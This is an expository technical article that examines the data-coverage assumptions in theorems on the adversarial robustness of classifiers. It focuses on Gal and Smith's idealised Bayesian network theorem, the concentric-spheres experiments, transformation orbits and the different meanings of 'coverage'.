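# Data-coverage assumptions in theorems on classifier robustness

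## What do robustness theorems assume about a classifier and its data?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" and "dog". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes until the function classifies a set of examples correctly. Such a network can classify new photographs very accurately and still fail when somebody alters one by an amount too small for a person to see. Szegedy and colleagues described these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, in 2013, and stronger attacks soon defeated many of the defences that researchers proposed in the following years.

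A robustness theorem offers a way out of that cycle by proving that classifiers of a certain kind have no adversarial examples, or none within a given distance of the data. Every such proof rests on assumptions, some about the classifier and others about the data. A common assumption about the data is coverage, which requires the training examples to account in some way for every input the classifier will have to handle. In one version, every valid input is a transformed copy of a training example, such as a rotated one. In another, every valid input lies within a fixed distance of a training example. Whether either requirement is reasonable depends on its exact meaning, which takes some vocabulary to state.

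### The data and the space around it

A training set is a finite list of inputs with their labels. Theorists usually treat each entry as an independent random draw from a data distribution, which determines how likely each kind of input is. The inputs that this distribution can produce are the valid inputs, and together they form its support. For a cat-and-dog classifier, the support contains photographs of cats and dogs, including ones nobody has taken. Television static is outside the support, even though it is also a grid of pixel values and an ordinary classifier will label it "cat" or "dog".

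Valid inputs are rare among possible inputs. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* that choosing pixel values at random would practically never produce a natural-looking image. But slightly deforming a natural image can produce another natural image. A set that is sparse but smooth in this way behaves like a surface. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that high-dimensional data often lie on such a surface, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

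Koulakis and Seibold (2026) use the dSprites image collection as a test case in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*. Each image shows a square, an ellipse or a heart on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels, so it is described by 4,096 numbers. But for a given shape, four numbers determine the image: the shape's size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. The images of hearts therefore form a four-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space. The difference, 4,092, is the codimension. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue that high codimension is a large part of why classifiers are vulnerable, because it gives an attacker many directions in which to leave the surface.

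Nobody has a list of the factors underlying real photographs, and researchers can only estimate how many there are. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has a dimension between 26 and 43, although each image consists of 150,528 numbers. There is also some evidence that images lie on several surfaces rather than one. Brown and colleagues found in 2023 that images of one class seem to share a connected region, while different classes occupy separate regions with different dimensions, according to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026). Theorems on robustness often assume this kind of structure, with a separate manifold for each class and a gap between the manifolds.

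These assumptions are idealisations. The dimension of the support may vary from place to place, or the data may only cluster near a surface without lying on it, as Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge. Koulakis and Seibold also object that guarantees often depend on constants, such as how sharply the surface bends, that nobody can check directly on realistic data. This objection applies to much of the theory.

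### Accuracy, and declining to answer

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs from the data distribution that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change an attacker could make, up to a fixed size. Since making no change is always allowed, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and in practice it is much lower. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares image classifiers trained specifically for robustness. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, these had clean accuracies of 82 to 94 per cent and robust accuracies of 27 to 64 per cent against an attacker who could shift each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The robust figures are upper estimates because they come from running known attacks, which can miss errors.

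Networks without such training do far worse. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 correctly classified test images and looked for the smallest change that would alter the label, then for the smallest such change in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The changes became noticeable to the eye only after about fifty directions with an ordinarily trained network, and after about twenty with a robustly trained one. So the errors near a typical image lie in many directions, not just at a few isolated points that a search happens to hit.

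A classifier can also *abstain*, which means returning "don't know" instead of a class. In the usual formal version, given in *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022), one function f proposes a label, a second function g returns 1 or 0, and the system outputs f(x) only when g(x) = 1. The acceptance rate is the share of valid inputs for which the system outputs a label. The literature on abstention, including *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), calls this share "coverage", but theorems on training data use that word for something else. A training set may cover the data even if the classifier abstains on half of it, so "acceptance rate" is the less ambiguous term.

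### Two definitions of an adversarial example

The central theorem on transformed copies comes from Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. They consider a two-class classifier that outputs p, the probability it gives to class 1. They fix a small threshold ε and suggest 0.1. An output above 1 − ε counts as a confident answer of class 1, an output below ε counts as a confident answer of class 0, and anything in between counts as "don't know".

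Under one definition, an input is adversarial if it lies far from the training data and the classifier still gives a confident answer. "Garbage" images, which resemble nothing in the training set, are the standard example. An input is also adversarial if it results from a small change to another input and the classifier confidently gives the two inputs different answers.

This definition does not refer to correct labels. A classifier could therefore be confidently wrong about a valid input close to its training data, and equally wrong about everything around that input, without having an adversarial example there. If two valid inputs from different classes lay very close together, a classifier that labelled both correctly and confidently would count as having an adversarial example. The definition makes sense only if the classes are some distance apart.

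Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define an adversarial example differently. They surround each class manifold with a tube of all points within distance ε of it (Gal and Smith use ε for a probability). An adversarial example is any point in one class's tube that the classifier gives a different label. The correct label matters here, and an error on an unmodified valid input also counts. Their classifier must assign a class to every input, so it cannot avoid adversarial examples by abstaining. Gal and Smith's classifier can, so their theorem needs an extra condition.

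### Sufficient conditions, and empty ones

Gal and Smith prove that certain conditions are sufficient for a classifier to have no adversarial examples, in their sense of the term. A classifier that doesn't meet these conditions may still be robust for some other reason. Although the theorem assumes coverage, the claim that robustness requires coverage would therefore need its own proof.

One condition is stronger than another if it guarantees the other but not the reverse. For example, "the training set contains every valid input" is stronger than "every valid input lies within a distance of 0.1 from some training example". A theorem that reaches the same conclusion from a weaker assumption applies to more classifiers and datasets, and a theorem whose assumption is strong enough may apply to none.

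A theorem can be vacuous because nothing satisfies its conditions. For example, a proof that all classifiers trained on every possible photograph are robust might be flawless, but nobody could train such a classifier. Gal and Smith acknowledge this risk. Their theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian neural network, which averages the outputs of many networks, weighting each by how probable it is given the training data. They stress that they have not proved that such an idealised network exists, and they use experiments to test how closely real networks approach it.

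A theorem about robustness alone can also be vacuous because a useless classifier satisfies its conclusion. For example, a classifier that abstains on every input never gives a confident answer, so it has no adversarial examples by Gal and Smith's definition. A look-up table that repeats the stored label for each training photograph and abstains on everything else is also robust, but it is useless on new photographs. Gal and Smith point out that many models are robust in this trivial way. They therefore also want the classifier to accept valid inputs, which the look-up table fails to do. To ensure that the classifier accepts all of them, they require every valid input to be a transformed copy of some training example.

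### The concentric spheres

In early 2018, many researchers believed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, and several groups had built defences on that belief. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested it in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a simple dataset whose distribution they knew exactly. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, both centred at the origin, and the label identifies the sphere. Within each sphere, every point is equally likely.

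The support is exactly these two spheres, and points of different classes are at least 0.3 apart. Each sphere has 499 dimensions, so the codimension is only 1. A perfect classifier only needs to check whether a point's distance from the origin is above or below 1.15.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a fairly ordinary network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere, so its true error rate is unknown. They describe the rate as below 1 in 10 million, which is reasonable but slightly generous, because a network with exactly that error rate would still make no errors on 20 million points about 13 per cent of the time.

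They then attacked the network with a search that started from a random point and moved step by step in the direction that most increased the network's error. After each step, the search rescaled the point to its original length, so the point stayed on its sphere and kept its true class. The search still found misclassified points. Points on the inner sphere were on average 0.18 from the nearest misclassified point, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The misclassified points were valid inputs in a region as densely populated as any other.

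A second network in the same paper shows how so accurate a classifier can hide so many errors. This "quadratic" network can only draw an ellipsoid around the origin. In suitably rotated coordinates z₁, …, z₅₀₀, it places a point on the inner sphere if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1,

where the α's are numbers that depend on its training. It is perfect if and only if every α lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. For a random point on the inner sphere, however, each squared coordinate is about 1/500, and the sum comes out close to the *average* of the α's. As long as the average is right, the individual values hardly matter to random test points. They matter a great deal to an attacker, who can move the point towards a single axis whose α is above 1. After training on one million points, this network too made no errors on 20 million random tests, while most of its α's were outside the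 permitted range (325 of the 500 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a caption).

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a bound that applies to any classifier, not only their networks. If a classifier gets a given fraction of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, this bound is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1 per cent and about 0.23 for an error rate of 1 in 10 million, so cutting the errors a hundred-thousandfold only a little more than doubles it. This is because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever the equator is drawn, so even a cap that covers a small fraction of the sphere extends almost to the equator.

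The bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network on the full 50 million points, every α landed in the permitted range and there were no adversarial examples left to find. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) likewise argues that a method based on distances between points gives a nearly perfect classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) misreads Gilmer and colleagues when it credits them with showing that adversarial examples exist on the spheres "even for an optimal classifier".

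The bound also does not carry over directly to images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises similar theorems for balls and cubes, but these also concern data spread evenly over a simple shape. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that took up 1 per cent of the data and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the data. A real network with a slightly lower error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A network's errors on real digits can therefore be much closer to the data than its error rate requires.

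The experiment showed that adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold and that random testing, even on 20 million points, can miss them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell later described the spheres as "under-sampled", which is surprising given 50 million examples of a two-class problem. Yet the number of examples cannot be the whole explanation, because the same 50 million were enough for the quadratic network but not for the ordinary one. Ruling out such errors therefore depends on both what the training set contains and what the classifier does with it.

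## When does a training set cover the data under a set of transformations?

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a slight shift to the left, so a classifier that ignores such shifts needs only one of the two versions in its training set. Gal and Smith's coverage condition extends this to all valid inputs, requiring each one to be a training example or a transformed version of one. How strict the condition is depends almost entirely on which transformations are allowed.

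### Transformations and orbits

A transformation is a function t that turns any input into an input. Write p(y | x) for the probability that an input x has the label y under the data distribution. In their Definition 2, Gal and Smith take T to be the set of all transformations t for which

p(y | x) = p(y | t(x)) for every training input x and every label y.

These are the label-preserving transformations. For images, the examples they give are translations and local deformations.

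Applying every member of T to every training input produces the augmented training set, in which each copy has the label of its original. This set can be infinite even if the training set has only two entries. Gal and Smith use it only in their proof, to represent what a classifier gets from its built-in invariances, and nobody trains a network on it. A classifier is invariant to t if it gives t(x) the same output as x. If it classifies x correctly and is invariant to every member of T, it also classifies every copy of x correctly.

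The orbit of x is the set of inputs that transformations in T can turn x into. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, give the example of rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which give a photograph an orbit of four images. Orbit coverage means that every valid input lies in the orbit of at least one training example. Gal and Smith also express this as a requirement that the training set contain at least one input from each equivalence class, which is a group of inputs that T makes interchangeable.

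### The spheres, with and without rotations

The number of training points needed to cover the concentric spheres depends on T. A rotation about the origin keeps a point at the same distance from the origin, so it preserves the label. Any point on a sphere can be rotated to any other point on it. If T contains all rotations, each sphere is therefore a single orbit, and two training points, one per sphere, cover both spheres. Gal and Smith use this example to argue that a rotation-invariant network trained on two points is as good as one trained on every point of both spheres.

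Suppose T contains only the identity, the transformation that changes nothing. Each orbit is then a single point, so a training set covers only the points it contains. No finite training set can cover the spheres, because they have infinitely many points. Even with the 50 million examples that Gilmer and colleagues used, a new random point has zero probability of being covered.

Many sets of transformations between these two are still too small. Flipping the signs of some of a point's 500 coordinates preserves its distance from the origin, and there are 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰) ways to do it. That still gives only finitely many copies of each training point, so infinitely many points remain uncovered. An infinite T can also be too small. For example, rotations that leave the first coordinate unchanged can't move a training point to any point with a different first coordinate, so a finite training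 set covers only finitely many of that coordinate's infinitely many possible values.

The general obstacle to coverage is that a smooth family of transformations with k parameters can spread one example over a surface of at most k dimensions, and finitely many such surfaces can't fill a support with more than k dimensions. Rotations in 500-dimensional space have 124,750 parameters, so this limit doesn't rule out coverage. Translations of an image have only two, and Mallat (2016), in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, calls them weak symmetries for this reason.

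The dSprites images vary only in shape, size, orientation and position. If T contains only translations, every combination of size and orientation needs its own training example. If T also contains resizing and rotation, three training images are enough, one for each shape. For ImageNet, where estimates of the dimension range from 26 to 43, a finite training set could achieve orbit coverage only if T included at least 26 independent ways of changing a photograph without changing its label.

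### Every input, or every valid input?

Gal and Smith state the coverage condition in two different ways. Section 5 of their paper requires "every point in the input space" to belong to the trajectory of some training point, while Appendix A requires this only of "every valid input". The first version is much stronger because the input space contains every possible grid of pixel values, including television static.

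Gal and Smith's own example does not satisfy the first version. Rotations preserve distance from the origin, so each possible distance has its own orbit. There are infinitely many orbits, and two training points represent only two of them. Gal and Smith mention the infinite number of orbits in Appendix B, when explaining why they can't simply train a third class for "don't know", but they don't connect it to the wording in section 5.

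The first version also conflicts with the rest of the theorem. Gal and Smith define an idealised network as one that outputs exactly 1 or exactly 0 on each point of the augmented training set, according to its label. If that set were the whole input space, the network would classify even static with certainty and would have no inputs left to reject. No such network could exist, because the theorem requires the output to vary continuously with the input. A continuous function that takes only the values 0 and 1 on the whole space must give every input the same class, but the training set contains two classes. The wording in section 5, read literally, therefore makes the theorem vacuous.

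They probably didn't intend it. In the same sentence, they explain full coverage as confident answers on inputs that are likely under the data distribution, which suggests they meant valid inputs. The accompanying formula, 𝒳/𝒯 ⊆ **X**, doesn't resolve the question because it compares a set of classes with a set of points. Only the wording in the appendix fits a classifier that must reject invalid inputs.

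Even with that wording, Definition 2 needs a small correction. It refers to the label probabilities of t(x), which are undefined if the data distribution never produces t(x). For example, if all natural photographs of cars are upright, turning one upside down gives an image outside the support, and the definition doesn't determine whether that rotation belongs to T. Shao and colleagues handle such cases by assuming that the label of x applies to its whole orbit. The alternative is to admit only transformations that turn valid inputs into valid inputs, which is all that coverage requires.

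### One example per class

Definition 2 restricts a transformation only through the label probabilities at the training points. This permits a great deal, though Gal and Smith don't discuss how much.

Suppose every valid input has one definite label. For any photograph of a cat, in the training set or not, let t turn every training cat into that photograph and leave all other inputs unchanged. This t preserves the label probabilities at every training point, so it belongs to T. The orbit of a single training cat therefore contains every possible photograph of a cat. The same argument applies to dogs, so a training set of one cat and one dog covers all the data.

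The definition includes *all* transformations that qualify, so we cannot avoid this by leaving t out. The coverage condition then holds for any training set with an example of each class, and it adds almost nothing to the theorem. The difficulty moves to the other condition, which requires an idealised network to give the correct output on the whole augmented training set. That set now includes every valid input, so assuming such a network means assuming a solution to the classification problem.

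If labels are ambiguous, the same definition can make coverage impossible. Some handwritten digits could be a 1 or a 7. A digit that is a 7 with probability 0.70 can't be a transformed copy of one that is a 7 with probability 0.71, so each distinct probability needs its own training example. If the probabilities vary continuously, no finite training set is enough. The theorem's assumption about ambiguity doesn't rule out this case, because it only requires that no training input appear with both labels.

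Requiring the transformations to be invertible or smooth doesn't help much. Ruffini (2016), in *Models, networks and algorithmic complexity*, considers all the invertible maps of image space that never move an image out of its class. He proves that, together, these maps determine the classifier except for the names of the classes, and concludes that learning a class is equivalent to learning its invariances. The orbits are again the classes, and the training examples contribute only the names. Adding smoothness doesn't change this if each class forms a single connected manifold, because a standard result in topology then provides a smooth, invertible map of the manifold that takes any chosen point to any other.

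Coverage is a meaningful condition only if T is defined by something other than the labels, such as a list of familiar operations like shifting and resizing. Gal and Smith come close to this in their informal discussion, where they derive the transformations from the network's architecture. For example, a translation-invariant network yields translations. The architecture then guarantees the invariance condition, and coverage becomes the difficult one to meet. Their formal definition reverses this by deriving T from the data distribution.

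### Composition and inverses

A set of transformations is closed under composition if applying one member and then another always has the same effect as applying a single member of the set. It is closed under inverses if, for each member, the set also contains a transformation that undoes it. A set with both properties is a group, such as the set of rotations. Definition 2 doesn't require T to be a group.

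If the transformations form a group and x can be transformed into y, then y can be transformed into x, and both have the same orbit, meaning the set of inputs they can be transformed into. Any two orbits are therefore either identical or disjoint. Shao and colleagues note that this division of the input space doesn't depend on the data distribution. The smallest training set that covers the data has one example from each orbit that contains valid inputs, and any valid input in that orbit will do.

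Cropping has no inverse, since it removes the edges of a photograph and can't restore them. A training set that contains the photograph therefore covers the crop, but one that contains only the crop doesn't cover the photograph. Cropping therefore doesn't divide images into equivalence classes in the ordinary sense, so the two forms of Gal and Smith's condition are not equivalent here.

Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations* by starting from an equivalence relation instead of a group. They declare a photograph and its crop equivalent, in both directions, and can treat added noise the same way. But equivalence is transitive, so if a photograph of a gull and one of an aeroplane can both be cropped to the same patch of blue sky, all three images are equivalent. Dubois and colleagues therefore have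 to assume that inputs with different labels are never equivalent.

Without closure under composition, transformations that each preserve labels on the training inputs can change a label when applied in sequence, and Definition 2 allows this too. Suppose t turns a training cat into a new cat, and s leaves every training input alone but turns the new cat into a dog. Both belong to T, since Definition 2 only restricts what they do to training inputs, and the new cat is not one. Applying t and then s turns the training cat into a dog, so closing T under composition would put cats and dogs in the same orbit. Requiring members of T to preserve label probabilities at every valid input, not only at the training points, prevents this.

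Under Definition 2, adding data can reduce coverage, and this stronger requirement also prevents that. Suppose T can contain only rotations and the inputs are handwritten digits. A half-turn changes a 6 into a 9 but leaves an 8 as an 8. If the training set contains only 0s and 8s, the half-turn satisfies Definition 2. Adding a single 6 disqualifies it, and an upside-down 8 that was covered before may no longer be. Under the stronger requirement, the half-turn doesn't qualify, whatever the training set contains.

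But the stronger requirement is hard to satisfy with realistic transformations. Mallat writes that symmetries that hold at every input are usually hard to find, and works mostly with local ones, which preserve the label only if the change is small enough. How small depends on the input, because a deformation that leaves one digit in its class may change the class of another. Local symmetries also can't be composed freely. For example, rotating a 6 by five degrees leaves it a 6, but doing so 36 times turns it into a 9.

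### Fewer examples, more invariance

Adding transformations to T can only enlarge orbits, so it can only make coverage easier. It also requires the network to be invariant to more transformations.

Dubois and colleagues quantify the benefit for an encoder, a network that converts inputs into lists of numbers for a simple classifier. If the encoder gives all equivalent inputs the same numbers and keeps different equivalence classes suitably apart, one labelled example per equivalence class is enough to classify every input. For K equally likely equivalence classes and n random examples, the worst-case expected error is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, which is also the expected share of equivalence classes without an example. With 1,000 examples, this is about 37 per cent for 1,000 equivalence classes and 0.004 per cent for 100. They conclude that transformations should be as strong as possible while preserving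 labels, but expect that practical training will not produce encoders this good.

Requiring invariance can do serious harm even when it brings no benefit. In an example from Shao and colleagues, the possible inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, but the data contain only 1 and 2, both with the label 0. The only classifier available gives the label 1 to negative numbers and 0 to positive ones, so it makes no mistakes on the data. The example then adds a transformation that flips a number's sign and assumes that it preserves labels. Flipping the sign doesn't turn 1 into 2 or 2 into 1, so it saves no training examples, but the only accurate classifier isn't invariant to it. Shao and colleagues show that training on transformed copies outside the support can reduce accuracy on ordinary data for similar reasons.

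The choice of T therefore determines how much is required of the training set and how much of the network. If T contains only the identity, the training set must contain all the data, whereas if T contains every map that Definition 2 allows, the network must already classify the data correctly. A theorem with a coverage condition is informative only if T lies between these extremes, and whether trained networks are invariant to the transformations in such a T is an empirical question.

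### Other meanings of "coverage"

Gal and Smith mostly use "coverage" for the acceptance rate, which is a property of the classifier, whereas orbit coverage is a property of the training set and T. The two can differ sharply. One point from each sphere gives complete orbit coverage under rotations, but Gal and Smith point out that an idealised Bayesian network without rotation invariance would abstain almost everywhere else on the spheres. Its acceptance rate would therefore be close to zero. Conversely, a classifier that never abstains accepts every valid input, however poor its training set.

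An acceptance rate can also change while the training set stays the same. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) take a trained network and choose how confident it must be to answer. On ImageNet, they guaranteed with 99.9 per cent probability that the correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses on only 2 per cent of accepted images. The network accepted almost 60 per cent of the test images. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the two usual ways of setting this trade-off, neither of which involves examining the training set. One fixes the error rate and maximises acceptance, and the other fixes acceptance and minimises the error rate.

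In conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single one, coverage is the probability that the set includes the correct label. The user chooses a tolerance α, and the method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this probability is averaged over both the training set and the new input, so the method doesn't guarantee that level of coverage for any particular input. The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines as the examples having the same joint distribution in any order. Exchangeability doesn't ensure that the training examples represent every kind of input, and it generally fails for an input an attacker has chosen after seeing the classifier.

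A classifier can have high conformal coverage and still be useless. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) notes that a method that always outputs the set of all labels has a coverage of 1. With two classes, outputting both labels amounts to abstaining, so a classifier that abstains on every input has perfect conformal coverage and an acceptance rate of zero.

People also describe a training set as covering the inputs that lie "between" its examples. This usually means the inputs in the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new inputs almost never lie in the hull when the data have more than about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem that, for random points in a d-dimensional ball, the training set needs roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples before a new point is likely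 to lie in the hull. In 500 dimensions, this is about 4 × 10⁷² examples. A low-dimensional data manifold doesn't help if it curves through many dimensions, because the number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the manifold.

Whether a point lies in the convex hull of the training set is largely unrelated to whether a transformation can carry a training point to it. A new point on the outer sphere is never a weighted average of other points from the two spheres, however many there are, but rotations of two training points, one on each sphere, cover both spheres. The average of a cat photograph and a dog photograph lies in the hull of a training set that contains both, but it usually isn't a valid input. With enough points on the outer sphere, the hull also contains the whole inner sphere, which belongs to the other class.

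Using a network's internal representations changes how many test examples lie in the hull of the training data, but does not make the hull more useful. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected some of the 512 numbers by which a trained network represents an image. With 10 numbers, 90 per cent of ImageNet's test images lay in the hull of the training images, but with 30 only 1 per cent did. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) found that most test examples lie in the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks, but that hull membership predicted accuracy less well than several measures of how close an example was to the training data.

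## Why does a theorem about robustness need coverage?

Orbit coverage doesn't limit what a classifier does between valid inputs or far from them, and adversarial examples can appear in both places. Gal and Smith handle these regions with a separate condition that the network must be uncertain about inputs away from its training data. Their proof of robustness uses that condition but not coverage.

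### The premises

The theorem is about a network whose output p, the probability of class 1, varies continuously with the input. It needs Assumption 1, that no training input appears with both labels, because no network could fit both labels for the same input.

This assumption is slightly too weak. Transformed copies can make the training set ambiguous if the labels are partly random, although Gal and Smith remark that they can't. Suppose two handwritten digits each have a 70 per cent chance of being a 7 and a 30 per cent chance of being a 1, and in the training set the first happens to be labelled 7 and the second 1. A transformation that turns the first digit into the second preserves the label probabilities, so it belongs to T. The augmented training set then contains the second digit with both labels. Appendix A of the paper avoids this problem by making the stronger assumption that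 each input has only one possible label.

Definition 3 requires an idealised network to fit the augmented training set exactly. Real networks usually only approach outputs of 0 and 1, but the rest of the proof works just as well with 0.01 and 0.99.

Away from the augmented training set, a single idealised network can output anything. Gal and Smith therefore average many of them. A Bayesian network starts with a prior distribution over its adjustable numbers, called weights. The training data turn this into a posterior distribution, which favours weights that fit the data. The averaged output is

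p(y | x, **X**, **Y**) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | **X**, **Y**) dω,

where ω stands for the weights, and **X** and **Y** for the training inputs and their labels. At a training point of class 1, every network in the average outputs 1, so the average is also 1. Elsewhere the networks may disagree, and the theorem relies on this disagreement to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

### Uncertainty as disagreement

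An averaged output of 0.5 can arise in two ways. The individual networks may all output 0.5, as they should for a fair coin toss. Or half of them may output 0 and the other half 1, because the training data don't determine which answer is correct. Only the second is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove.

Gal and Smith separate the two using entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a label is. For two classes it is

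H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. Definition 4 then takes epistemic uncertainty to be the mutual information between the label and the weights:

I(ω, y | D, x) = H[y | x, D] − E[H[y | x, ω]].

D is the training data, and E is an average over the posterior distribution. The first term is the entropy of the averaged output, and the second is the average entropy of the individual outputs. Their difference measures how much we would expect to learn about the weights if we were told the label of x.

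If every network outputs 0.5, both terms are 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. If half output 0 and half output 1, the first term is still 1 bit but the second is zero, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If half output 0.1 and half output 0.9, the first term is again 1 bit and each output has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

### From continuity to robustness

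By Lemma 1, each point in the augmented training set has a ball around it in which the network confidently gives the correct class. For example, if ε, the threshold for a confident answer, is 0.1, the output stays above 0.9 within some distance δ of a point of class 1, because it is 1 at the point itself and changes continuously. Around a point of class 0, the output similarly stays below 0.1. The radius δ can differ from point to point.

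Under Definition 5, an idealised Bayesian network must have epistemic uncertainty above H(ε) everywhere outside these balls. H(ε) is 0.47 bits when ε is 0.1. According to Theorem 1, such a network has no adversarial examples.

For an input outside all the balls, the entropy of the averaged output is at least the mutual information, because the term subtracted in the formula can't be negative. The entropy is therefore above 0.47 bits, so p is between 0.1 and 0.9. This output counts as "don't know", so the input isn't adversarial. An input inside a ball gets the same confident output as the training point at the centre, and Gal and Smith conclude that it can't be adversarial either.

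### What coverage adds

The proof does not depend on which inputs are valid. If we replace the augmented training set with the original one throughout, every step still works. The theorem then also applies to a network that behaves almost exactly like a look-up table of its training photographs. Such a network is robust but useless on new photographs.

If every valid input lies in the orbit of a training example, then it belongs to the augmented training set, and Definition 3 requires the network to classify it correctly. Coverage therefore guarantees that clean accuracy and the acceptance rate are both 100 per cent. Gal and Smith mention the orbit condition in a remark after Definition 2, as something one would demand for full coverage, not as a premise of the theorem.

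Appendix B illustrates the two conditions by comparing several classifiers on the concentric spheres, each with a finite training set. One of these, an RBF network, bases its output on the input's distance from stored points, and the appendix assumes that this output fades to "don't know" quickly enough.

| Classifier | Adversarial examples on the spheres | Confident answers far from the spheres | Acceptance rate on the spheres |
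|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Possible | Possible | High |
| Rotation-invariant network | None | Possible | 100% |
| Bayesian network | None | None | Near zero |
| Rotation-invariant Bayesian network | None | None | 100% |
| RBF network | None | None | Near zero |
| Rotation-invariant RBF network | None | None | 100% |
| Nearest neighbour with rejection | None | None | Near zero |

Appendix B doesn't give acceptance rates for the first two classifiers. The ordinary network's rate follows from the experiments of Gilmer and colleagues, and the rotation-invariant network's rate follows from Definition 3.

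All the classifiers that can reject unfamiliar inputs are robust, whether or not they are invariant to rotation. Invariance raises their acceptance rate from almost zero to 100 per cent. A rotation-invariant network that can't reject inputs has only coverage. It classifies every point on both spheres correctly, so an attacker restricted to the spheres can't fool it, but it may still give confident answers to meaningless inputs off the spheres.

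Nearest neighbour with rejection gives an input the label of the closest training example, unless that example is too far away. Gal and Smith suggest that this method could also reach full acceptance if it compared inputs by features that ignore rotation. They prefer the Bayesian approach partly because no single distance threshold suits all regions, since the threshold should be small where data are dense and large where they are sparse.

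### Gaps in the proof

Gal and Smith's proof has two weaknesses that they don't discuss. One, which is easy to repair, is that their balls don't include their own surfaces. The output is above 0.9 just inside a ball of class 1, so by continuity it is at least 0.9 on the surface, and its entropy there is at most H(0.1). But some of that surface lies outside every ball, where Definition 5 requires uncertainty *above* H(0.1). No network trained on two classes can satisfy both requirements, so the theorem is vacuous if read literally.

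Two thresholds solve this. The balls extend to where the output reaches 0.8 or 0.2, and the output must still have more than 0.47 bits of uncertainty outside them. Confident answers, those above 0.9 or below 0.1, can then occur only inside a ball, where they still agree with the label at its centre.

The more serious problem is that the proof compares a perturbed input with the centre of the ball it ends up in. Gal and Smith's definition of an adversarial example compares the perturbed input with the original input, which may lie in a different ball. The theorem does not rule out a small step from one ball into another of the opposite class.

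The output of a rotation-invariant network depends only on a point's distance from the origin, so the spheres reduce this to a one-dimensional problem. Valid inputs lie at distances 1 and 1.3. Let p be the probability that a point belongs to the outer sphere. Suppose the output of each network in the average switches steeply from 0 to 1 somewhere between distances 1 and 1.01, with the switching points spread evenly over that interval. The averaged output then rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the distance increases from 1 to 1.01.

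| Distance from origin | Averaged output p | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Inner sphere |
| 1.005 | 0.5 | Don't know |
| 1.01 | 1 | Outer sphere |
| 1.3 | 1 | Outer sphere |

Moving a point on the inner sphere outwards by 0.01 produces a confident wrong answer, although the spheres are 0.3 apart. The theorem's conditions, even with the repair, allow this. The networks disagree in the narrow zone where the answer changes, as Definition 5 requires, and the moved point, at radius 1.01, lies inside the ball around a training point 0.29 away on the outer sphere.

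Class separation alone doesn't exclude this case, since the classes on the spheres are already separated. The balls also need a maximum radius. If valid inputs of different classes are at least s apart and no ball has a radius above r, an attacker has to move a valid input by at least s − r to reach a confident wrong answer. Any two inputs that get confident answers of opposite classes are at least s − 2r apart. On the spheres, a maximum radius of 0.1 gives minimum distances of 0.2 and 0.1. A maximum radius also makes the claim about garbage images meaningful, because without one, a ball could include inputs far from all the data.

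Gal and Smith probably had balls of similar sizes in mind. They informally describe an idealised Bayesian network as resembling a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which a length scale determines how far from the data predictions become uncertain. But their formal definition doesn't include a length scale.

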